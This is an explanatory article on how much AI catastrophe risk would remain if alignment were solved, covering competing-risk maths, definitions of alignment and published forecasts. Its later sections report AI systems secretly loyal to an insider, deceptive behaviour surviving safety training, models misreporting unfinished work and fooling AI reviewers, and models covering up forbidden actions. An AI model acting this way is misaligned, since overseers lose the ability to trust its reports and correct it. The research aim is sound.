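# How much AI catastrophe risk would remain if technical alignment were solved

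## What does "remaining risk" mean, and how is it worked out?

An AI catastrophe is a global disaster that artificial intelligence causes or makes much worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. Extinction is the obvious example of an existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives another, in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live badly. Some authors also discuss s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Counting only extinction would miss several of the dangers that alignment leaves in place, because most people would survive them.

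Estimates of AI catastrophe usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed the best people at it. The danger that gets the most attention is misalignment, where a system's goals conflict with what people intended. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) breaks the argument into steps: some AI systems become capable enough to threaten humanity, some of those acquire goals that differ from human goals, they seek power as a means to those goals, and people end up permanently disempowered, which is called an AI takeover. Experts differ widely on how likely a takeover is; according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider it implausible and others think even extinction is possible.

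Technical alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people mean it to pursue. Remaining risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe given that developers have solved that problem. (Authors disagree about what would count as solving it, which is the next section's subject.)

Some risk would remain because an AI that faithfully serves its principal, the person or body whose instructions it follows, will also serve a principal with terrible aims. Many well-behaved systems can also combine to produce a bad result that no principal asked for. Five sources of risk come up often. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause great harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. The second is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize illegitimate control of a state. The third is a war between great powers over who will lead in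 AI, which might start with a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. The fourth is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them. The fifth is lock-in, in which a cruel or fanatical person in command of the most capable systems uses them to make a regime last indefinitely.

These rest on some conditions that a technical solution doesn't change. Developers and states are in a race, so even a careful one may deploy too early for fear of a less careful rival. Whoever gets advanced AI first could gain a military, economic and political lead that no regulator could undo. If AI produces nearly all wealth, ordinary people lose the leverage that their labour gives them, and countries without AI companies have little to bargain with. The race is the one condition whose place on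 this list is debatable. A developer in a hurry might skip a safety method that works, but it has selfish reasons to use it, since a catastrophe would harm its own staff along with everyone else.

### The share of risk and the risk that is left

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe from misalignment at 20% (m) and from all other AI sources combined at 10% (n), counting no catastrophe twice. Both figures are invented. Total risk is 30%, and a third of it doesn't come from misalignment.

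That third is a ratio between two dangers, though people sometimes mistake it for the danger that would remain if alignment were solved. Another forecaster who puts m at 2% and n at 1% gets the same third, but thinks the danger with alignment solved would be only about 1%.

It is also tempting to say that the remaining risk is just n, so 10%. This is closer but still a bit low. Picture a hundred possible worlds. Misalignment ends 20 of them, something else ends 10, and 70 come through. Now take misalignment away and change nothing else. The 20 rescued worlds don't go straight to safety, because they now have to face misuse, coups, war and the rest like everyone else. How often do those dangers prove fatal? Among the 80 worlds that misalignment never ended, they were fatal in 10, or one in eight. If the rescued worlds fare the same, another 2.5 are lost, and the total comes to 12.5 in a hundred.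 In general:

remaining risk = n / (1 − m)

With the figures above, the remaining risk is 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5%. Solving alignment removes a 20-point risk but lowers total risk by only 17.5 points.

The correction grows with m and is negligible only when m is small. Someone with m at 90% and n at 5% has a remaining risk of 50%. That person may sound relaxed about coups and wars when quoting the 5%, but the figure is low mainly because a misalignment catastrophe would usually happen first.

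Medical statisticians also face this problem, because a patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer. They use "crude probability" for the chance of dying from a disease when other things may kill the patient first, and "net probability" for the chance in a hypothetical world where nothing else can. *Cancer outcomes research* notes that if two groups of patients face a similar cancer hazard, the group with more deaths from other causes will have a lower crude probability of cancer death. Remaining risk is a net probability, while n is a crude probability.

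The official tables in *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death* (Curtin and Armstrong, 1988) show how removing one cause of death would have changed life expectancy for Americans in 1979–81. A white male had about a 21% chance at birth of eventually dying of cancer. Eliminating all cancer deaths would have raised his life expectancy from 70.82 years to 73.68, a gain of less than three years, because men who didn't die of cancer would die of other things, often not much later.

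The chances of surviving independent dangers also multiply. In the example, 0.80 × 0.875 gives the 70% of worlds that survive. People are not good at reasoning about such combined risks. In the experiment reported in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025), participants dividing a budget among independent existential risks spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the worst odds of survival.

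### What has to be true for the formula to work

The formula treats the rescued worlds as typical. A more general version drops that and writes r for the chance that a rescued world meets some other AI catastrophe:

remaining risk = n + m × r

If r is zero, the remaining risk is 10%. If r is one, every rescued world is lost anyway and the remaining risk is 30%, the same as before alignment was solved. So m and n alone only give a range of 10% to 30%, and even that assumes solving alignment doesn't change the other dangers. Getting to 12.5% takes further assumptions.

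One is about timing. The formula is exact if the danger from misalignment comes before the others. If it always came last, the worlds it ended would already have survived everything else, so r would be zero and the remaining risk would be 10%. If both dangers were present throughout, with misalignment always twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, the remaining risk would be about 11.2% (one minus the cube root of 0.7). These differences are small next to the uncertainty in any real estimate of m or n, but with the pessimist's 90% and 5%, the remaining risk could be anywhere from 5% to 50% depending on timing.

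The next assumption, that the categories don't overlap, is a more serious problem. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks (harms that emerge from how AI fits into society, with no single culprit), but say that most real cases will mix them. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. Even the label "loss of control" is ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it mainly for systems that actively undermine oversight, but also recognises a passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. The passive kind sounds much more like gradual disempowerment, and a forecaster who counts it under m will get a different answer from one who counts it under n.

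*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an essay for a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tries to build two categories that don't overlap, and ends up with about 6% for each. Under its rule, if a misaligned AI degrades public understanding and this leads to nuclear war, the whole case counts as loss of control. That is reasonable, but the choice of rule changes the result. If 3 of the 10 worlds in n are also among the 20 in m, the formula gives 7/80, or 8.75%, when those 3 are assigned to misalignment, and 10/83, or about 12%, when they are assigned to the other dangers. A rule for sorting cases can't settle whether the war would have happened anyway with an aligned AI, which is what we would really want to know.

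In their life tables, Curtin and Armstrong remove only the deaths from a disease. They assume that each person who would have died of it returns to normal health at that moment, while the disease stays as common as before and can still hasten deaths from other causes. They note that removing the disease too could be expected to lower mortality further. Solving alignment would be more like removing the disease, because it would also eliminate lesser misbehaviour by AI systems that wouldn't cause a catastrophe by itself but might make a crisis worse. So n/(1 − m) could be somewhat too high.

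The remaining risk also depends on whether the forecast assumes that AGI is built. According to the international report, loss of control requires three things: AI capable enough to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. Alignment addresses the propensity, but a world can also escape catastrophe because one of the other two is missing, for example because nobody built AGI in the period. Suppose that was true of 30 of the 80 worlds without a misalignment catastrophe, and that those 30 had no AI catastrophe of any kind. Those worlds provide no evidence about how dangerous aligned AGI would be, and excluding them raises the remaining risk from 10 in 80 (12.5%) to 10 in 50 (20%). This is a bigger shift than any of the timing effects, so it is worth checking whether a published figure already assumes AGI before using it in the formula.

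### Learning of success and bringing it about

The last assumption, that the other dangers are independent of alignment, is probably false, because haste and hostility increase both kinds of risk. According to the contest essay, intense competition makes misaligned AI more likely and also worsens the catastrophes in which humans keep control. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they estimate net probabilities of death. The method in *Estimating causal effects in the presence of competing events using regression standardisation* requires the analyst to account for causes shared by the death under study and the deaths that compete with it.

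Splitting the hundred worlds in half shows what a common cause does. In 50 careful worlds, developers always solve alignment, and other AI dangers end 5% of them. In 50 hurried worlds, misalignment ends 20, and other dangers end a quarter of the remaining 30. In total, misalignment ends 20 worlds and other dangers end 10 (2.5 careful and 7.5 hurried), the same as before.

If we learn that developers have solved alignment, that is also evidence about what sort of world we live in. For simplicity, we assume they solved it in exactly the 80 worlds where misalignment caused no catastrophe. Of those 80 worlds, 50 are careful, so the probability that ours is careful rises from 50% to 62.5%. The remaining risk is 10/80, the same 12.5% as before. This case is observed success, and n/(1 − m) gives its remaining risk.

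In imposed success, every world instead receives a working solution, including the hurried ones that would have failed, but nobody becomes more careful as a result. Other dangers then end 5% of the 50 careful worlds and 25% of the 50 hurried ones. That is 15 of the 100 worlds, so the remaining risk is 15%. The rescued worlds are all hurried, so r is 25% instead of 12.5%.

Greaves draws the same distinction when she asks what it means for an event to bring about a loss of expected value. Suppose humanity discovers that a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent. The discovery is terrible news, but it is not what ruined the future. Conditioning, the ordinary way of updating on evidence, can't distinguish an event that brings about a loss from one that only reveals it. Greaves leans towards counterfactual imaging, which takes each world where the event didn't happen and moves its probability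 to the worlds that would have resulted if it had. Assuming that a hurried world gets the alignment solution but stays hurried is a rough version of imaging.

The right figure depends on who is using it. A forecaster who learns that alignment has been solved needs the observed figure, while a funder deciding whether to pay for alignment research needs the imposed figure, because the grant will not make the rest of the world more stable.

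The gap could also run the other way. In the contest essay's scenarios, misalignment is somewhat less likely where one AI project dominates than where several compete. If that is right, news of success is also weak evidence that few people control AI, which should worry anyone who fears a coup. Imposed success could also change the dangers themselves. If reliable obedience makes AI more useful to a would-be dictator, other dangers will end more of both the careful and the hurried worlds, and the 15% is too low.

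## What counts as having solved technical alignment?

How much risk remains depends on what counts as solving technical alignment. Researchers use "alignment" to mean different things, from an AI doing its tasks well to an AI acting on the values humanity would hold after long reflection. AIs aligned in these different senses could respond very differently if a president who expects to lose next month's election asked them to help cancel it.

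On the least demanding definition, an aligned AI does the tasks people give it in the way they prefer. Developers have a commercial reason to build this kind because customers pay for it. It is also the easiest kind to train, since people can write a sample of a good email but not of a just society. If the president wants an emergency decree, this AI drafts a competent one. It may refuse if its developer trained it to turn down such requests, but the definition doesn't require that. The definition also doesn't require the AI to care whether the decree works, so if the courts are certain to strike it down, the AI may not mention this unless the president asks.

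Intent alignment is a stricter standard. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the usual definition: an AI is aligned with its operator (its principal) when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples for someone who would have preferred oranges is still aligned if it was trying to get what that person wanted. An aligned AI could even build a misaligned one by mistake. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used "intent alignment" as the more specific name for this property.

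An intent-aligned AI would understand that the president wants to stay in office and that the decree is only a means. It would warn that the courts will object, and perhaps suggest a postponement that judges are more likely to accept. This is worse for the voters than the AI that just drafts what it is told to. What the president "wants" is open to some argument, and Christiano admits that this is the most problematic part of the definition. Maybe the president also hopes to be remembered as a democrat, and a good assistant would mention that. But if the president hears this and still wants to cancel the election, an intent-aligned AI helps.

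A value-aligned AI acts on good or widely shared values even when its principal wants something else, so it would refuse. Its designers would have to decide whether it should also warn the courts or quietly sabotage the plan, and what it should do when good values conflict with widely shared ones, for example if most citizens want the opposition banned.

The most demanding definition requires the AI to follow idealised human values, meaning roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in 2004 under the name "coherent extrapolated volition". Its appeal is that present values may be badly wrong, as many past ones were. Such an AI would very probably protect the election. It might also do things that almost nobody alive today wants, which could look a lot like an AI takeover to the people living through it.

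An AI can meet a stronger definition without meeting a weaker one. The AI that helps the president is intent-aligned but not value-aligned, and the AI that refuses is the reverse. The two kinds behave alike only when the principal is decent. Moving from intent alignment to value alignment takes some power away from the person in charge, who often also pays for the system.

### Who has the solution, and for how long?

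Even people who agree on intent alignment can mean different things by "solved". One developer might have a working method that its competitors lack. Suppose five developers contribute equally and independently to a 20% risk of a misalignment catastrophe. If one of them solves the problem but doesn't share the solution, the risk falls only to about 16%. It could fall further if the safe developer's AI helped to contain the others, but that benefit would depend on having powerful aligned AI first, and it would give one company a great deal of power. The misalignment term drops out of the sums in the previous section only if everyone capable of building dangerous AI has the solution and uses it.

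Hurried developers might ignore an alignment method for years if it doubles the cost of training or makes the product noticeably worse. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, raises a similar worry about human oversight of AI. If developers can make a perfectly controlled system much more powerful by making it slightly less controllable, they will be tempted to do so, and over a long period the temptation could be overwhelming. Developers could face the same tradeoff with alignment. So "solved" should probably mean that aligned systems cost about as much as unaligned ones and work about as well.

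The solution must also work on later systems. A technique that works on this year's models may fail on models that are far more capable or that were designed by AI systems. Small failure rates add up. If the method had a 1% chance of failing fatally on each new generation of AI, the chance of at least one such failure over fifty generations would be about 40%.

Reliability also has to cover situations in which the AI would gain by disobeying. An AI might try to do what its principal wants because it shares the principal's goals, or because cooperating is its best option, much as an employee works for a wage. Both motives produce the same behavior until the AI could get more by taking over. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith 2025) aims for enough control over an AI's motivations to prevent it from going rogue even where going rogue could succeed. An AI that behaves well only because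 it is weak wouldn't meet that standard.

The last choice is whether refusing harmful requests is part of alignment. It isn't part of Christiano's definition, since an AI that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is doing what the terrorist wants. But for most AI systems, the principal could be the user or the developer. If the developer wants its model to refuse such requests, a model that refuses is aligned with the developer, even if the user objects. Researchers often count refusal as part of alignment. One of the failures addressed in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

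If solving alignment includes making AI refuse harmful requests, that removes some of the risk of misuse by ordinary customers. Refusal doesn't stop a developer that wants to cause harm, or a government that can order the developer to remove the refusals. It also can't prevent all misuse by customers, because a user with terrible plans may ask for the same help as a user with good ones.

### An AI with a secret loyalty

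Suppose now that the AI belongs to the country's election commission. An engineer who supports the president has trained it to serve the president while appearing to work for the commission. It behaves perfectly in tests, but on election night it serves the president. Does this count as a failure to solve alignment?

Christiano's definition describes alignment between an AI and a particular operator, so a system that is loyal to a president instead of its official owner is aligned with the president and misaligned with the owner. An insider who planted such a loyalty in a company's most capable model could use it to seize power. Forecasters who count this as misalignment will expect solving alignment to prevent it, while those who count it as a coup will expect the danger to remain.

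I think the ability to give an AI a chosen goal should be separated from the ability to find out what goal it already has, though people usually treat them as one. An engineer who wants to make an AI secretly loyal needs only the first. If solving alignment only gives us better ways to instil goals, secret loyalties become easier to create and probably harder to remove by accident. If it also lets the AI's owner or an independent inspector check whose goals the system serves, most secret loyalties should be found. The check is worth having anyway, because the owner can't otherwise tell a secretly loyal AI from one that developed a hidden goal by itself. Ordinary safety training may not be enough, since experiments have shown that deceptive behaviour can survive several kinds of it.

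But even a perfect check only protects the official owner. If the president controls the commission, the AI doesn't need a secret loyalty.

### How the definition changes the answer

Under the strongest definition, in which a superintelligence is aligned with humanity's idealised values, almost no risk remains. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, treated this case as guaranteeing a "strong utopia", in which the future achieves at least 95% of its potential value. Little could go wrong if an AI pursued what we would want on reflection and was powerful enough to achieve it.

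This condition is hard to meet, because someone has to decide to build such an AI and whoever has the power to stop them has to let it happen. A president who wants to cancel an election, for example, would be unlikely to allow it. Suppose again that there are a hundred possible worlds, and that developers achieve intent alignment in 80 of them but direct the AI towards idealised values in only 20 of those. Under Soares's condition, those 20 worlds are safe. The other 60 now count as worlds where nobody solved alignment, even though their AI systems do exactly what their principals intend, but reclassifying these worlds doesn't make the people in them any safer.

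*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the view, common among people who expect superintelligence, that outcomes are close to all-or-nothing and depend on alignment. The paper rejects this view and argues that people should also prepare for the many other upheavals that very rapid AI progress would bring. Some of this disagreement is probably about what "alignment" includes, but some is about how AI will develop. Someone who thinks a single superintelligence will soon determine the outcome has reason to care mainly about its goals, while someone who expects many AI systems serving many principals has to worry about what the principals do to each other.

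Alignment also appears to remove the whole danger in the model that Cappelen and his co-authors build, but for a different reason. They describe four layers of protection, any one of which would save humanity:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. This is the alignment layer.
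- AI has dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable the systems that have them.

The probability of destruction is the chance that all four layers fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. If the alignment layer has a 100% chance of working, it is zero, whatever the other figures are.

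That zero is little evidence of how much risk would remain, because the model assumes that humanity survives if this layer works. For the layer to work, Cappelen and colleagues require only "AI indifference", meaning that the systems have no wish to destroy humanity, even as a means to something else. An AI that cares only about obscure mathematics could qualify. Their standard for survival is also fairly low, as it includes a world where AI systems hold political control but leave people free in their personal lives. Indifference doesn't protect people from a terrorist who wants to destroy humanity, unless the AI also refuses to help. The paper names misuse by terrorists as one of the most prominent routes to destruction, but only its first layer explicitly rules it out.

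Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the alignment layer will hold. They argue that companies will train AI workers to promote the company's success, and that because companies often conflict with one another, these workers will conflict with people too. This is an odd objection to alignment in Christiano's sense, since an AI that fights for its employer is doing what its principal wants. They also argue that AI systems will compete with people for scarce resources and control, that developers will keep replacing indifferent systems with more useful ones, and that existing alignment techniques inspire little confidence.

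In *Defending Alignment*, a published commentary, Svarc argues that none of this amounts to a serious challenge. Nation states also have long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but it doesn't follow that they will destroy humanity. To show that, Svarc says, one would need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons together with facts about the people likely to control them. He makes a similar point about the claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. A father needs some power to look after his children, but that doesn't mean the benefits of more power always outweigh the drawbacks. He also notes that half the examples in a list of alignment failures that Cappelen and colleagues cite are older than the training method they criticise.

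Svarc's replies seem right as far as they go, because the arguments he attacks leave out the step from conflict to destruction. But he doesn't try to show that alignment will succeed, and his comparison with states is less comforting if it does. Under intent alignment, states would still have weapons and rivals, and they would also have much more capable assistants.

The question of remaining risk is most interesting under intent alignment, where AI systems reliably try to do what their principals want. A much weaker standard leaves a lot of misalignment, while the strongest assumes away the dangers that people cause. Under intent alignment, most of those dangers remain, and some may be worse.

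### Can anyone solve alignment once and for all?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants AI development to stop until the alignment problem has been solved. This assumes that the problem will eventually be solved. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that it never will be.

His first complaint is that alignment has no fixed target. People disagree about values and change their minds, and AI systems may change what people value, so succeeding at alignment can change the target. He also warns against judging alignment by results, because any bad outcome can count as unintended unless the intention is fixed in advance. If an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and transformers later did terrible damage, it would be strange to conclude that the AI had been misaligned.

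Großmann then argues that even with a fixed target, nobody could guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every case. He cites proofs that checking an alignment property across all possible inputs is computationally intractable for some kinds of system and impossible for others. Testing covers only a finite number of cases, and even very rare failures happen often in a system that people use millions of times.

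The best reply to Großmann, which he considers himself, is that approximate alignment may be good enough. The proofs concern the worst case and a completely general method of checking. They don't rule out engineers making a particular system safe enough, and Großmann accepts that narrow alignment problems can be solvable. He answers that rare failures accumulate and can spread from system to system. That is a fair warning, but most failures aren't catastrophes. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times in a billion, and the world could survive this if the failures are small and unconnected. The remaining risk depends on the chance of a failure that nobody can recover from, and the proofs give little indication of how large that chance is.

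His third argument is that well-behaved systems can produce bad results together. In one study he describes, groups of AI agents built from models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. He concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. If he is right, we can still ask what risk would remain after alignment, and we have reason to expect it to be well above zero.

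The part of Großmann's argument I would keep is that people have to maintain a solution to alignment. A forecast of remaining risk should therefore include how long the solution lasts, because one that fails after ten years only postpones the danger from misalignment.

### How close are current models?

No current model meets the condition, and researchers disagree about how far off the best ones are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought that most language models of the time were pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is more pessimistic, based on day-to-day use. It describes AI systems that played down problems in their own work and sometimes convinced AI reviewers that they had finished something when they hadn't.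 Occasionally this worked even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating.

Researchers have made progress on alignment failures they know how to measure. Chen and his co-authors had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten of these failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and the improvements carried over to models more than four times larger. But the agents could measure their progress with benchmarks. A hidden goal that no benchmark detects is much harder to fix, and it matters most for the risk of a takeover.

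Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that its model Claude took during evaluations and internal use. That December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved towards work that could help within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. A model that hides a forbidden action from its developer is not trying to do what the developer wants, so it fails even Christiano's test, which includes no requirements about anyone's values.

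## How much remaining risk do individual authors' figures imply?

People who work on AI often express their worries as a p(doom), their probability that AI leads to some kind of catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine these odds, so the numbers are personal judgements. They also vary enormously. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance of extinction below 0.01%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it above 99.99%.

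A single p(doom) isn't enough to work out the remaining risk, because the formula n/(1 − m) needs separate probabilities for misalignment (m) and for all other AI catastrophes (n). An explicit estimate of the chance of catastrophe once developers have solved alignment would be better still, but authors rarely give one. Most of the newer figures, from 2025 and 2026, are still totals or estimates of misalignment alone. Even the online tool that Herrington's group built for splitting up one's own p(doom) has no branch for catastrophe after alignment is solved. It divides the risk by whether the danger comes from one AI or several, and by whether the AI expects the harm it causes.

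A few authors have published enough figures to calculate the remaining risk. The remaining risks below, and the other numbers labelled "derived", are this reference's calculations from those figures, and the authors might not accept them.

### Forecasts that separate misalignment from the rest

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment appeared in the last section, published his best guesses about several versions of the p(doom) question. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays them out as diagrams. He put a 46% chance on humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. That figure has three parts:

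- 22% for an AI takeover.
- 9% for extinction by other means, such as a more destructive war or terrorism.
- 15% for other failures during a period of very fast change, such as creating a permanent dystopia, making unwise commitments or somehow driving ourselves crazy.

So m is 22% and n is 24%, and the derived remaining risk is 24/78, or about 31%.

The 31% is calculated as if takeover would come before the other dangers. Christiano puts them all in the same turbulent decade, so it may be fairer to treat them as simultaneous risks in constant proportion, which gives a derived 27%. The scope of "solved" matters more. Christiano splits the 22% into 15% for takeover by systems that people build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. If the solution keeps working on later generations, both parts disappear. If it covers only the systems that people build themselves,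 the 7% stays, and the derived remaining risk rises to 31/85, about 36%.

Christiano said to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. If his total moved between 33% and 66% while the split between takeover and everything else stayed the same, the derived remaining risk would move between about 20% and 50%. He added that only the 15% had much to do with his day job, and that he had thought just a bit in passing about the other questions, which are the ones n depends on.

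One objection to this way of counting is that a terrible future isn't always irreversible. A reader gave the example of an immortal dictator whom AI keeps in power. The reader argued that whether this ruins the future for good depends on one person's psychology over thousands of years, about which we know very little. The dictator might mellow or go mad. A thousand years of tyranny followed by something good would still be a horror, but it wouldn't belong in Christiano's 46%. Christiano doesn't say how much of his 15% consists of dictatorships. If a third of that 15% turned out to be recoverable, the derived remaining risk would fall from 31% to 24%, and if all of it did, to 12%. The objection is right about irreversibility, though people deciding what to work on may not care much whether a tyranny lasts a thousand years or forever.

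Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, is far more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, written in 2024, he gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He put 35% on extinction because people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems, and another 50% on a slower extinction after that stage, as industry gradually shifts from serving people to serving machines. With m at 35% and n at 50%, the derived remaining risk is 50/65, or about 77%.

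The formula suits Critch's forecast unusually well. He has confirmed that the two categories don't overlap. If a loss of control leads to extinction by way of industry, he counts it towards the 35%. He puts most of the loss-of-control risk (28 of the 35 points) before 2030 and most of the industrial risk (40 of the 50) between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. The danger from misalignment therefore mostly comes first, as the formula requires. The formula still assumes that the worlds saved from loss of control would be as dangerous as the rest. Without that assumption, his figures show only that the remaining risk is between 50% and 85%.

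His second number is so high because he expects some people to let it happen. He thinks 1–10% of humanity will tolerate an economy that no longer needs humans, out of selfishness, short-sightedness or a belief that AI should replace us, and that the process will make this minority steadily more powerful. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction to serve other goals. He says technical solutions to AI obedience don't address this problem.

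This is some evidence that such people exist, but it falls far short of establishing a 50% chance of extinction. Conversations with colleagues are not a random sample, and the other 90–99% of people would have strong reasons to resist. One reader also asked why extinction would come through industry, since technology advanced enough to replace the whole economy would probably give someone a quicker way to kill everybody, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed that loss of control was more likely to cause an extinction completed within a decade, but replied that his forecast runs to 2050. If the reader is right, some of the 50% may belong under misuse or accidents, but the derived 77% wouldn't change because those dangers also count towards n.

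Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger, gave much lower numbers in 2025. He was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think it nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it. Adelstein listed five things that might prevent this, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

- Nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough by default (70%).
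- Researchers solve alignment by more sophisticated methods (70%).
- A near miss frightens people into shutting the AI down (60%).
- The AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He gave about an 8% chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. Excluding the 2.6% of cases where all five fail, the remaining risk derived from these figures is 8/97.4, still about 8%.

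The formula treats every world without a misalignment catastrophe as if developers had solved alignment, and Adelstein's steps allow a check on this shortcut. On his numbers, superintelligence is aligned by default or by design in about 82 worlds out of 100. In another 10, nobody builds it, and in 5 or 6, a misaligned one is built, but people stop it or it can't do enough damage to cause a catastrophe. If all 8 percentage points of other risk fell in the 82 worlds with aligned superintelligence, the derived remaining risk would be about 10%, so the shortcut makes little difference here. The 8% is the weaker input, because Adelstein introduces it in a single sentence and spends his effort on the 2.6%.

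### Why the second number varies so much

Sources other than misalignment account for more than half of the risk in all three forecasts: 52% for Christiano, 59% for Critch and 75% for Adelstein. These shares are also derived. Adelstein's forecast has the highest share from other sources but by far the lowest remaining risk. Solving alignment would lower Christiano's total risk by a third, Adelstein's by slightly less than a quarter and Critch's by about a tenth.

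Christiano and Critch differ mostly in how well they think the world copes when things go wrong. Christiano thinks the world is reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures, because nothing outside civilisation pushes it back on course. Critch expects competition to keep pushing the world in the wrong direction even when most people don't want it to.

Another reader, who was the most optimistic about the world's robustness, replied to Christiano with a rough model. This reader gave AI a 40% chance of being able to take over before anyone solves alignment, and misuse a 10% chance of being existentially bad. They then set aside 33% of all probability for outcomes that fit none of their categories, which they labelled "???". That left 24% for takeover, 31% for doom of any kind, including takeover, and 36% for a fine outcome.

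Putting 24% and 7% into the formula gives a derived remaining risk of 9%, which is slightly too high for this model. The reader's numbers only multiply out if cases of both misuse and takeover count as misuse, so removing takeover leaves the misuse figure at about 7%. The 33% for strange outcomes is a much bigger problem, because the derived remaining risk is 7% if none of them is a catastrophe and 40% if all of them are. Since n is meant to cover every AI catastrophe other than misalignment, it should include some allowance for outcomes forecasters haven't thought of, though most don't publish a figure for these.

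While building their tool, Herrington's group came to think it significantly more likely than before that a powerful, otherwise aligned AI would cause a catastrophe by mistake. They had assumed that an AI would cause one only if it wanted to, and hadn't thought much about accidents. They offer the analogy of a chimpanzee, who might suppose that a species clever enough to reach the moon would never be foolish enough to alter its own climate. Under intent alignment, these accidents are part of the remaining risk, but none of the three forecasts above gives a separate figure for them.

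### Totals that don't come apart

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment, put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. He gave the figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, recorded in August 2025 and published in January 2026. His figure is probably the easiest to misread. By doom he meant a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are still alive. His main reason was competition. He said that throughout history living things have had to turn into something unrecognisable or die, and that humans are now in the same position.

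Duvenaud's 70–80% is his total p(doom), not his estimate of the risk with alignment solved. In the interview, the host asked him to divide his p(doom) between sudden and gradual disempowerment, and he answered with a total. Shortly before, he had said that the future he considers most likely is one where people slowly lose some of their power and then "screw up alignment", or where a much faster takeover happens, so the figure must include a good deal of misalignment. It could be misread because Rob Wiblin's summary of the episode gives it immediately after explaining Duvenaud's thesis that people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully served its operator.

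The remaining risk depends heavily on how much of the total comes from misalignment. Taking 75% as the total, if misalignment accounts for 25 points, the derived remaining risk is 50/75, or 67%. If it accounts for 50 points, the remaining risk is 25/50, or 50%. He gave no split, so both of these are invented.

The interviewer then asked how much lower the number would be if Duvenaud thought a dynamic future full of intelligent beings was good, even if he didn't find what they did beautiful. Duvenaud said 5–10%, which would mainly be the chance that a single stable power takes charge and gets its values mostly wrong. Since his forecast of what will happen is the same in both cases, about nine-tenths of his doom estimate consists of futures that a person with different values might welcome. The lower figure isn't conditional on alignment either, because that power could be a misaligned AI as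 easily as a human dictator. The higher figure depends heavily on whether competition would win in the end, and Duvenaud said that his intuitions about this were very weak and that nobody should take his answer very seriously.

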